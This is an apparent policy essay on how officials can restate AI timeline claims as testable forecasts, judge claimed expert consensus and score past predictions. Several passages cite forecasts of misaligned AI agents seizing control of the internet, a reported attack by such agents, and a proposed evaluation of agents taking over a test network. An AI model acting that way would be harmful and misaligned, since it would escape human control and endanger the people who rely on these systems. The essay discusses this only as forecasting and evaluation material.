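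"Likely" is the safest of the three words, but it covers 25 percentage points in ICD 203, and the directive binds analysts, not chief executives. "Unlikely" is more dangerous in security policy, because a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe falls within its official range. Kent saw this problem too, and advised writers to use a few more words when something important had a 30 percent chance of happening.

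### Three statements from 2026

In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of" seizing control of the whole internet. He was describing agents more capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July, but about as badly aligned with what people want. In his June essay, he wrote that if the scaling laws held for another year or two, "we are likely to get" powerful AI.

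The remaining statement is from Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee that AI companies were starting to train AI to do the whole research process, beyond the coding it already does. His guess for when they would succeed was "about 50% chance by end of 2028".

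| | Amodei, September | Amodei, June | Kokotajlo, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | AI agents are able to take over the internet | Powerful AI exists | AI does the whole AI research process |
| **Date** | March to September 2027 | Implied: mid-2027 to mid-2028 | End of 2028 |
| **Probability** | None | "Likely", if the condition holds | About 50 percent |
| **Conditions** | AI keeps improving quickly and stays as misaligned as it was | Scaling laws hold for a year or two | None stated |
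| **Belief or possibility** | Possibility | Belief | Belief |

#### Kokotajlo's testimony

Only Kokotajlo's statement can be scored as it stands, though a test for "the whole research process" would improve it. His organisation, AI Futures Project, already has a good model for such a test. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An official could ask the same question about researchers, and ask which outsiders would have enough access to a company to answer it.

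The restated forecast also needs a condition. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The testimony doesn't include this assumption. If it applies, and an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a slowdown big enough to push the event past 2028, the official's figure should be 0.8 × 50, or 40 percent. Kokotajlo also asked the senators to intervene, suggesting that companies cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to, say, 10 percent. If Congress took his advice and the event didn't happen by 2028, the forecast would be void rather than wrong, but only if the condition had been recorded beforehand.

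#### Amodei's June statement

The definition of powerful AI is long, and most of it is hard to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from November 2025, made Anthropic's earlier forecast testable by reducing the definition to three abilities: carrying out AI research with virtually no human help, doing the same for remote scientific work at a typical company or laboratory in most fields, and doing the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast would have failed if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. Anthropic's wording had varied between "could" and "expect", so Redwood Research assumed a probability of 50 percent. Its own estimate was about 6 percent. Because both figures refer to the same event and date, the gap between them reflects a real disagreement about AI progress.

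The June statement also needs a test of its condition that doesn't depend on the outcome. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, would serve, and the AI Futures Project put its growth in the summer of 2026 at about 15 points a year. With invented figures that Amodei would have to replace with his own, the restatement might read:

> There is an 80 percent chance that the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by at least 12 points a year until June 2028. If it does, there is a 70 percent chance that by 30 June 2028 at least one company's AI will be able to do AI research with virtually no human help.

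The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, plus a little for the chance that the event happens even if the index slows. If Amodei gave the condition only a 50 percent chance, the total would fall to about 35 percent. Ignoring the small addition, an official could tell a minister that the event is more likely than not only if Amodei gave the condition more than about a 71 percent chance (0.5 / 0.7).

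The restated event is easier to achieve than powerful AI, since a system could automate AI research and still be poor at biology. So if the condition held and the event didn't happen, that would count against the original claim, but the event happening would confirm only part of it.

#### Amodei's September statement

"Could be capable" is the kind of doubled hedge that Kent wanted estimators to stop using. "Could" expresses a chance, and "capable" describes an ability. The sentence therefore concerns whether agents will have the ability to seize the internet, and leaves open whether they will try. Nobody can test the ability on the real internet, but evaluators could test it on an isolated network:

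> There is a 30 percent chance that by 12 September 2027 independent evaluators will find that a group of AI agents, without human help, can take and keep control of at least half of the 10,000 ordinary, up-to-date computers in a test network.

These figures are also only examples. The deadline is the end of Amodei's window, which gives his forecast the most time to come true. The evaluators would need access to unreleased models, since the agents that worry him might run only on a company's own computers.

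Whether agents would attempt it is a separate forecast. Suppose agents have a 30 percent chance of gaining the ability and, if they gain it, a 5 percent chance that some of them will use it unprompted within a year. The chance of an unprompted attempt is then 1.5 percent. Criminals or a hostile state could also direct such agents to do it, so the total risk is higher. A ministry that protects power grids should plan around the 30 percent chance that agents gain the ability, while a regulator deciding how far to trust a company's agents also needs the 5 percent estimate.

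### Common failures

A forecast with all five parts can still fail if its terms change afterwards.

#### A definition that moves

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that it had succeeded. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, put the chance that this announcement met a strict version of the milestone at only 43 percent, largely because the strict version required the system to be autonomous. The goal had an exact date, but "intern" could mean almost anything from a helpful assistant to a junior scientist. Writing the test in advance and naming a judge other than the speaker would fix this. Sceptics should do the same. Someone who cites AI's failures at arithmetic as proof that it can't reason, and then asks for something harder once it succeeds, has also changed the definition.

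OpenAI also has a target of March 2028 for a more complete automated researcher. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called this an internal goal and warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Redwood Research pointed out that it is unclear how much the target is a prediction and how much it is an ambition. An official should ask OpenAI for the probability that it will meet the target.

#### A date that slides

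In March 2025, Anthropic predicted on its website that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei's June 2026 statement points to a period centred on the end of 2027. The predicted date moved back by about a year in 15 months, so it came only a few months closer. This comparison is rough because only the later statement is conditional. But if a date moves back a month for every month that passes, the event never gets any nearer and nobody ever has to admit a mistake.

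In the formal version of its advice to the White House, Anthropic also made a forecast with a fixed deadline, writing that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. An official who wants to hold the company to a forecast should use that sentence, because a claim that something "will" happen is much easier to prove wrong than a claim that it "could".

Changing a date is often right. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his organisation published the change with its reasons. ICD 203 similarly requires intelligence analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from the last one they published. An official should keep every dated version of a claim, so that a speaker who revises it has to explain the revision.

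#### A condition that can always have failed

If powerful AI hasn't arrived by 2028, a defender of Amodei's June statement could say that the scaling laws must have stopped holding. The restatement uses an index to measure whether they held, because if the only evidence were that powerful AI hadn't arrived, the claim could never be shown to be wrong. Kent complained that estimators under pressure would write that something was probable "but only if ... if ... and if", without ever saying how likely each "if" was.

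Careful forecasters can also fail to state their conditions. When the AI Futures Project clarified its forecasts in 2026, it admitted that its supporting documents had implied the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. Like the members of Kent's board, they had published figures together without agreeing on what the figures meant. Sceptics can make a similar mistake when they claim that AGI will never come from "current methods". No result can disprove that claim if they can call every successful system a new method.

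### When the speaker can't give a number

A speaker may reply that the belief is honest but too vague for a percentage. Sometimes that is true, and an official who insists on a number will get an invented one. Kent described intelligence customers flattering and bullying analysts into estimating things nobody could estimate. For such cases he reserved the word "possible", without "very" or "distinctly", to mean that the thing was neither certain nor impossible and that the analyst couldn't say more. He hoped the word would prompt the reader to make contingency plans.

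A milder objection is that numerical ranges are acceptable but there are too many of them. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former analyst, argues that the seven ranges in ICD 203 require overly fine distinctions, and that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the writer handled used them. It proposes four broader ranges. The criticism is fair for a band as narrow as 45 to 55 percent, but it is no reason to refuse a wide one. An official would learn far more from "between 10 and 50 percent by 2030" than from "could".

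The official can also ask for probabilities at more than one date. The AI Futures Project's model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. One of the project's forecasters thought the model was too confident, so he lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. A speaker can similarly adjust a probability to reflect doubt about a method, and can report weak evidence separately, as in "about 40 percent, but I have little to base it on". ICD 203 also keeps an analyst's confidence separate from the likelihood of the event.

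If the speaker won't give even a range, the official should ask what they expect to see in the next six months and what would change their mind. These questions need no percentages, and the answers can be checked much sooner. Redwood Research found that Anthropic had published very few intermediate predictions alongside its 2027 date, so Redwood had to construct a month-by-month schedule itself.

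Some planners need a figure that nobody can honestly estimate. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide its nuclear material among weapons it had not yet built. The analysts called the figures assumptions for planning. They also printed a red warning across the tables against using the numbers without the accompanying cautions, in case someone separated the tables from the text.

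## Find out whose consensus it is

After restating a timeline claim as a forecast, an official also needs to clarify the claim that everyone close to the work agrees. Neither of the two best-known consensus claims about AI comes with a full account of who answered, what they were asked and how far apart their answers were.

### The San Francisco Consensus

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, uses the phrase "San Francisco Consensus" for a belief among AI developers that the technology will transform the world within a few years. Sadki (2025) reports in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* that Schmidt first used it as a kind of inside joke. In the July 2025 Paris talk that Sadki covers, Schmidt, who advises heads of state, said he tells governments they are unprepared and had "better get organized".

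Eric Schmidt, who named the consensus, was open about whose opinion it was. He described "a group of people that I work with", all in San Francisco, who had "basically convinced themselves" that the entire world would change within two to six years, or three on average. He also said that their agreement did not make them right. According to the organisers' summary, RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, his own estimate was about six years, at the far end of their range.

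In December 2025 Schmidt again gave two dates, this time for recursive self-improvement. He told an audience at Harvard that "the San Francisco people" would say two years and that he doubled it to four, as quoted in The Sociable's *‘I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit’* (2025). The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* mentioned his San Francisco Consensus and then gave only the four-year figure, so its readers could easily have taken Schmidt's own date for the group's. More often, people will take the group's date for Schmidt's, because it is sooner and has a catchier name. A ministry that planned around the San Francisco date in either talk would have been working to a deadline two or three years earlier than Schmidt's own.

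| Occasion | Whose belief | Event | Their date | Schmidt's own date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated talk | "Everyone who believes this" | Superintelligence | Within six years | Not given |
| Paris, July 2025 | People he works with | The entire world changes | Two to six years | About six years |
| Harvard, December 2025 | "The San Francisco people" | Recursive self-improvement | Two years | Four years |
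| Essay, December 2025 | "Many" AI experts | Superintelligence | Two to five years | Not given |
| Los Angeles, March 2026 | "Everyone I know" in San Francisco | Superintelligence | Two to three years | Not given |

The event being dated changes from one occasion to the next, so the dates do not form a series. In the undated talk, recorded in an unofficial transcript titled *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, Schmidt joked that everyone who believes in the consensus is in San Francisco. In March 2026 he said that everyone in San Francisco believes it, then corrected himself to "everyone I know, anyway", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026). These claims differ because the first would be true even if only fifty people believed in the consensus, as long as they were all in San Francisco.

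Schmidt's essay for a collection on the economics of AI, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes at length, has the most careful version of the consensus claim. He wrote that most of the people leading AI development agree that larger models will keep improving, that the timeline is much shorter than people used to expect, and that the benefits will be unprecedented. He attributes the estimate of two to five years only to "many" of them. So he reports majority agreement that powerful AI will come sooner than people once thought, but not on when.

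In *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt also acknowledges that some leading thinkers doubt today's language models offer a plausible route to AGI, that many Europeans are more sceptical about the pace, and that China has concentrated more on practical uses of AI than on AGI. An official in Brussels or Delhi who hears of "the consensus" should know that Schmidt limited it to one place and did not think everyone there shared it.

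### "The people building AI"

Jacob Coxon's resignation statement of September 2026 made a stronger claim about a larger group. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "The people building AI" might mean a few thousand researchers at the leading laboratories, or it might include everyone who writes AI software or designs AI chips. Coxon knew some of the researchers well, but he did not say he had asked them.

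The two Anthropic researchers who publicly agreed with him differed on the details. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade", as Newport quotes him in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. That period runs to 2036, about six years past Coxon's. Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen "in the next few years", as Solender reported. All three statements can be true at once. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10 percent and the risk were the same every year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4 percent (1 − 0.9^0.43). This only illustrates how much the date matters, because he said "more than" 10 percent and the risk would probably not be spread evenly.

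The claim covered a smaller group when other people repeated it. PBS reported Coxon as saying that "some working on AI development" believe AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. This version is easier to defend than what he wrote, but less useful to a legislator, since almost any view has some supporters in a large industry.

Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, but repetition doesn't show how common the worry is. The best available count is the 1,171 AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI research. The statement gave no date and did not predict extinction, and nobody knows how many employees read it and declined to sign.

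An official who needs to know what AI developers believe could ask the companies to let an outside pollster question a random sample of their research staff. With 400 anonymous replies, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, provided the respondents were typical. One question could be "What is the chance that AI will kill more than a billion people before 1 January 2031?" The answers would directly test Coxon's claim of consensus, but not whether his colleagues are right.

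### Dated forecasts side by side

Amodei and Hassabis discussed their forecasts at Davos on 20 January 2026. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) has a transcript. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, reminded Amodei that he had predicted a model with the abilities of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027. He replied that the prediction would not turn out to be "that far off", and later said that AI might be better than humans at everything in "maybe one to two years", or perhaps a little longer.

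Amodei's argument depended on the loop of recursive self-improvement. He thought models might be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. He accepted that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, since chips take time to make and models take time to train. He could easily see it taking a few years, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

Hassabis accepted that the loop might work for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But a chemist who asks AI for a new compound may have to make it to find out whether the AI was right. He also thought current systems were missing something, because solving an existing problem is easier than thinking of a good question or a new theory. He counted working robots as part of AGI, and experiments with hardware would slow the loop down.

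When Beddoes recalled that Hassabis had given a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade, Hassabis said he was on "the same kind of timeline". Later in the conversation he called his timeline "five to 10 years", which would mean 2031 to 2036 and doesn't quite match his first answer. Even on the shorter timeline, he and Amodei were about three years apart, although both had access to their own companies' unreleased models. Amodei said the gap came down to how fast AI developers could close the loop on programming. That explanation is more useful to an official than either date because it identifies which evidence would show who was right.

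By October Hassabis had moved much closer to Amodei. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, measured the change from the three to five years Hassabis gave in 2025, but it was larger compared with what he said in Davos. Shane Legg, his colleague at Google DeepMind, has also shortened his estimate. On 25 November Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50 percent, provisionally 65 percent, according to the news site Digg.

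The table also lists other people who have given a date. Vinyals and Zaremba spoke at a conference in Berkeley in August, 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarised a podcast debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher formerly at the forecasting group Epoch AI. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) compared the forecasts in the annual *State of AI Report*, published by the investor Nathan Benaich, with others.

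| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AI better than humans at everything | One to two years, maybe a little longer |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities, and working robots | 50% by the end of the decade; also "five to 10 years" |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
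| Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Vinyals, Google DeepMind; Zaremba, OpenAI | August 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | 2027 or 2028 |
| Schmidt, formerly of Google | December 2025 | Recursive self-improvement | Four years |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
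| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Benaich, investor | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |

Only two pairs of rows concern the same event. Vinyals and Zaremba expect recursive self-improvement a year or two sooner than Schmidt does. Kokotajlo and Erdil differ by at least 30 percentage points on the probability of AI that outperforms every human expert. That is a real disagreement, though Patel reported that both men thought the gap was not huge and that even the lower figure called for a serious plan.

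The people building AI also disagree about how far self-improvement has already gone. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, told the same Berkeley conference that today's technology was far from the full version, in which AI redesigns its own architecture. He saw the models that help design parts of other models as a precursor, and compared them to steam engines used in building the next steam engine. Two months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In his introduction to the text in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote that "we all may quibble over the details", but that it was "evident" that the early stages of the singularity had begun. His audience of bankers and economists might have taken this as the field's settled view. Sekhon and Clark may hardly differ about the facts, since a precursor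 and an early stage could be the same thing, but their words would lead a finance ministry to different conclusions.

Schmidt's position also seems to have changed. In March he said that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet". In late November the headline of a blog post, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026), quoted him as saying that it was happening now. The post gave no transcript, so an official should find the recording before relying on the quotation.

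Researchers who doubt short timelines are scarce in the table because few of them give dates. Erdil does, and his median for full automation is 14 years away. In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made a sceptic's case about recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). But steady progress could also lead to AGI by 2032, so doubting a sudden take-off is not the same as forecasting when AGI will arrive. An official should ask Naam for a dated forecast too.

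### What the surveys asked

A survey has a large advantage over Schmidt's circle of acquaintances because it uses a known list of people and a specific question. But people may later cite the survey to answer a different question.

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023. It wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15 percent of those it reached. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116.

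The two dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, were 69 years apart. They should have been close, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. A lobbyist could have quoted 2047 and a sceptic 2116, and both could truthfully have cited thousands of experts. The date for tasks had also moved 13 years closer in one year. When AI Impacts put the same question to a similar group a year earlier, their combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2060.

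The survey is also relevant to Coxon's claim. Depending on how AI Impacts worded the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. So in 2023 the worry was common among researchers, well beyond a few people at Anthropic, but it was not clearly a majority view and was not tied to 2030.

A more recent source than the 2023 answers is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) several times a year. The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to Lee, it defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10 percent of human experts in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median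 date for AGI was 2050.

That is more than twenty years later than Hassabis's date or Benaich's. The definition explains part of the gap, since it excludes a system that outperforms the experts at six times the cost, which a defence ministry might be willing to pay. The timing matters too, because the panel answered before the summer of 2026, when Amodei thought progress sped up drastically. Its superforecasters may also deserve less deference than usual. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they had underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months more than AI specialists did. Still, this is the only 2026 survey here that asked a chosen panel a defined question with a date, and an official told that "everyone agrees on 2028" can cite it as evidence of disagreement.

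Sceptics of near-term AGI also claim a consensus, based on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, cited the result as a reason to doubt claims that AGI is near.

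The question was about a method and didn't mention a date. Hassabis could have agreed with the 76 percent, since he told the Davos audience that AI might still need one or two missing ingredients, but he also thought there was about a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade. A researcher could also believe that scaling will work but will take until 2060. Suppose 76 of every 100 respondents doubt scaling. If 40 of them expect someone to find the missing ingredient by 2030, and 15 of the other 24 expect scaling to succeed by then, 55 of the 100 expect AGI by 2030. If the numbers are 5 and 10, only 15 do. The AAAI would have received the same answers in both cases.

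The survey is still weak evidence for later dates, since it is hard to predict when a discovery will be made. The researchers also answered by early 2025, so "current approaches" meant the approaches of that time. In late 2026, some of them might say that AI companies have already found one of the missing ingredients, while others might say that the companies have only scaled up the old approaches.

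Salvaggio makes a better point about the word "AGI". In Ben Buchanan's interview with Ezra Klein, the two men went through several definitions, from AI that does anything a person can do at a computer, but better, to systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio objects that the last definition would cover a pocket calculator. That is a little unfair, but Buchanan and Klein agreed that AGI was coming without settling what the term meant.

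### Why agreement among colleagues adds little

The errors of independent forecasters tend to cancel out, but colleagues who rely on the same evidence may all make the same error. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between errors, *r*, which is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's and 1 if everyone makes an identical error.

Suppose that *n* people are equally accurate, that the variance of each person's error is *σ²*, and that any two people's errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then *σ²*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. For *m* fully independent people it would be *σ²* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

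*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 20 people whose errors correlate at 0.5, *m* is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9. Adding more people of the same kind barely raises *m*, because it can never exceed 1 / *r*, which is 2 here. All 1,171 signatories of the July statement would also count as about 2. At a correlation of 0.1, the 20 people would count as 6.9 and the signatories as 9.9.

Close agreement also makes a group look more precise than it is. If each person's forecast of AGI is typically wrong by six years and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 forecasts will be spread around their own average by only about 4.2 years (6 × √0.5). An analyst who treated them as independent would divide that spread by the square root of 20 and report a margin of just under one year. The average would typically be wrong by about 4.3 years (6 / √1.9).

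Adding one outsider who is as accurate as each member of the group, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, therefore raises the effective number of opinions from 1.9 to 2.9. The most accurate weighted average gives the outsider about a third of the weight and each of the 20 insiders about 3 percent. An official with time for one more meeting should meet someone who works on different evidence, such as a specialist in chip production or an economist who studies how firms adopt technology.

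Nobody can observe *r* before the outcome is known, but an official can estimate it by checking whether people from the same group were wrong in the same direction in earlier predictions. The San Francisco group has many opportunities to develop the same errors. Each year a few hundred laboratory staff, researchers, safety campaigners and funders meet at a conference in Berkeley called The Curve. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes this October's meeting as friendly on the surface, with a "dark current of fear and dread" underneath. People who spend a weekend together in that atmosphere will probably leave with more similar forecasts, regardless of the evidence.

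Hiring has a similar effect. As Salvaggio points out, few students would train for a career building something they thought impossible. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young researchers think AGI is close. If 30 percent of them join an AGI laboratory but only 2 percent of the others do, the laboratory hires 60 believers and 16 others. Almost four in five of these hires think AGI is close, compared with one in five of the original researchers, even if nobody lies or changes their mind.

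Sceptics have the same problem. Academics who built their careers on methods other than large language models are also a selected group, and they read and cite one another. The 361 respondents who made up the 76 percent in the AAAI survey therefore represent far fewer than 361 independent opinions. Likewise, a perfect poll of AI company staff would show what they believe about AI timelines, but it would add perhaps two independent opinions about whether they are right.

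### What insiders may have seen

The best reply from those who trust the insiders is that the formula concerns errors, not opinions. Twenty bystanders who see the same car crash give matching accounts because the crash happened. AI company staff have used models that the public hasn't, and they know whether the latest training runs worked, so their agreement may come from good evidence that outsiders lack.

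If insiders do know more, their estimates deserve much more weight. Suppose an insider's date is typically wrong by two years and an outsider's by six. One insider's estimate is then as good as the average of nine independent outsiders' estimates, because an estimate's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its typical error. Even if insiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 20 insiders is typically wrong by about 1.4 years, roughly the same as the average of 20 independent outsiders. So an official should worry less about how many insiders agree than about whether they know more.

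An unreleased model is better evidence about the near future than about 2030. If a company releases its models four months after its staff begin to use them, the staff are four months ahead of everyone else. That could make them excellent judges of what AI will do next spring, and it might help a little with the slope of a longer trend. It cannot tell them whether progress will slow down in 2028. Amodei and Hassabis could each see their own company's unreleased models in January 2026, and they were still years apart. (Hassabis has since moved towards Amodei's date, but the public evidence also changed in those months, so the move doesn't reveal what he saw in private.)

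A government can test companies' claims to private knowledge without seeing any trade secrets. Outside evaluators who get access to a company's unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, can forecast dates for a few defined events before they start and again three months later. If their median date for fully automated AI research moves from 2032 to 2029, they have seen something that persuades people who don't work for the company. If it doesn't move, the insiders' confidence probably comes from something other than what the evaluators saw. Evaluators who spend months among enthusiastic staff may be swayed by the staff's beliefs as well as the evidence, so a second group should review the test results without visiting the office.

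Pollsters who survey staff could also record how much access each person has to the newest models. If those models convinced the researchers who work on them, the researchers should give different dates from colleagues in the company's legal or sales departments. If both groups give the same date, office culture or hiring is a more likely explanation.

Companies can also publish some of what they know. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also says that fully autonomous self-improvement had not arrived and was "not inevitable", which is more cautious than the consensus that people attribute to Anthropic's staff. A more useful figure would be how long a fixed research task takes staff with and without the newest internal model, measured the same way every quarter.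 An official could ask every company that tells the government AGI is near to supply that figure for its own staff.

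## Check past forecasts and measured progress

After restating a forecast and working out who shares it, an official can test it by checking how the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out and by looking at other people's measurements of AI. Officials should apply the same tests to people who say AGI is far away as to people who say it is near.

### Scoring a forecaster

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts in 1950, and forecasters of politics and technology now use it too. Write each probability *p* as a number between 0 and 1, and write the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average squared gap between them over *N* questions:

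*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Anyone can score 0.25 by answering "50 percent" to everything, so a forecaster who does worse than that has added nothing. (Brier's original version counted the gap for both outcomes, which doubles the scores, and some publications still use it.)

Suppose that a year ago two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answered questions about five possible AI events, three of which have since happened.

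| Event | Happened? | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a programming contest | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| The price of using a leading model halves | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| A company delays a model over safety tests | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Congress passes a law on AI testing | No | 60% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.04 |
| A leading company stops training models | No | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
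| **Brier score** | | | **0.24** | | **0.12** |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, because she said 60 percent each time and 60 percent of the events happened. But her forecasts would not have helped a minister decide which of the five to prepare for. Ben's calibration is worse, since his probabilities average 46 percent, but his score is twice as good because he mostly gave high probabilities to the events that happened and low ones to the events that didn't. Statisticians call this resolution or discrimination.

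Ben's mistake was his forecast for the delayed model. If he had ruled out a delay completely, his squared gap on that question would have been 1 instead of 0.49, and his score would have been 0.22, barely better than Ana's.

Five questions are too few to judge any forecaster. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70 percent chance, the share that happen will typically differ from 70 percent by about 14 points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 10). No AI executive has published close to ten forecasts that state a probability and have a known outcome.

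### The industry's record

#### Amodei and the 90 percent of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in "three to six months" and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He described the twelve-month outcome only as a possibility. He stated the 90 percent forecast as a belief, with a deadline of September 2025, but gave no probability and did not say whose code he meant.

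If Amodei meant everyone's code, he was wrong. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Google told investors that AI was generating nearly half of its code, and it was using AI more heavily than most companies. If he meant Anthropic's code, it is less clear whether he was right. He said that October that the forecast already held at Anthropic and some of its customers, but he published no data. A firmer figure came a year later, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the news site Infobae. The forecast therefore came true at Anthropic somewhere between roughly on time and a year late.

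Critics who said in September 2025 that Amodei's forecast had failed were right, if the forecast is read broadly. But anyone who concluded from the miss that AI was still many years from writing most of a leading company's code made a bigger mistake than he did.

He made a longer-range forecast at the same event, saying that in "two years, three years, maybe four years" models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". His forecast gives an official an event, a latest date of March 2029 and a probability, which is more than Anthropic gave the White House the same month. The late end of his range was about two years after the date on Anthropic's website. If his confidence is taken as 75 percent, his Brier score on this question will be 0.06 if such models exist by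 March 2029 and 0.56 if they don't.

A smaller forecast has nearly been settled. Amodei told the audience that Anthropic "may" that year reach the third of its AI safety levels, at which a model could let an unskilled person do dangerous work that normally takes a doctorate in virology. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards for that level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached it. The warning was reasonable, though Anthropic both made the forecast and judged the result.

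Amodei also recalled that in 2019 he and his colleagues had expected models to be earning billions of dollars and helping people to code within five years. Both things happened. But officials can credit a forecast only if someone wrote it down beforehand, so they should ask for the dated document. The scaling laws paper he co-wrote at OpenAI in January 2020 recorded the trend he relied on, but it did not cover revenue.

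#### Legg's even chance

Shane Legg's forecast is the best-documented long-range one in the industry. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. Human-level AI did not arrive by 2018, so that part of his forecast has a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is a perfect score.

Legg's widely quoted 50 percent forecast will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it comes true, so it is impressive only by comparison with what others expected. When the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, the typical respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040. If AGI arrives around 2028, Legg's distribution will have put far more probability near the right date than the typical respondent's did. Scoring his forecast will also require deciding whether what he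 now calls minimal AGI is the same thing that he called human-level AI in 2011.

#### Forecasts that failed

In March 2024 Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI the year before, wrote that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human within the next year. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had measured failed about half the time at software tasks that take an engineer five hours. American intelligence analysts use "probably" for chances of 55 to 80 percent. If Musk meant the same and his forecast is counted as wrong, his Brier score would be between 0.30 and 0.64.

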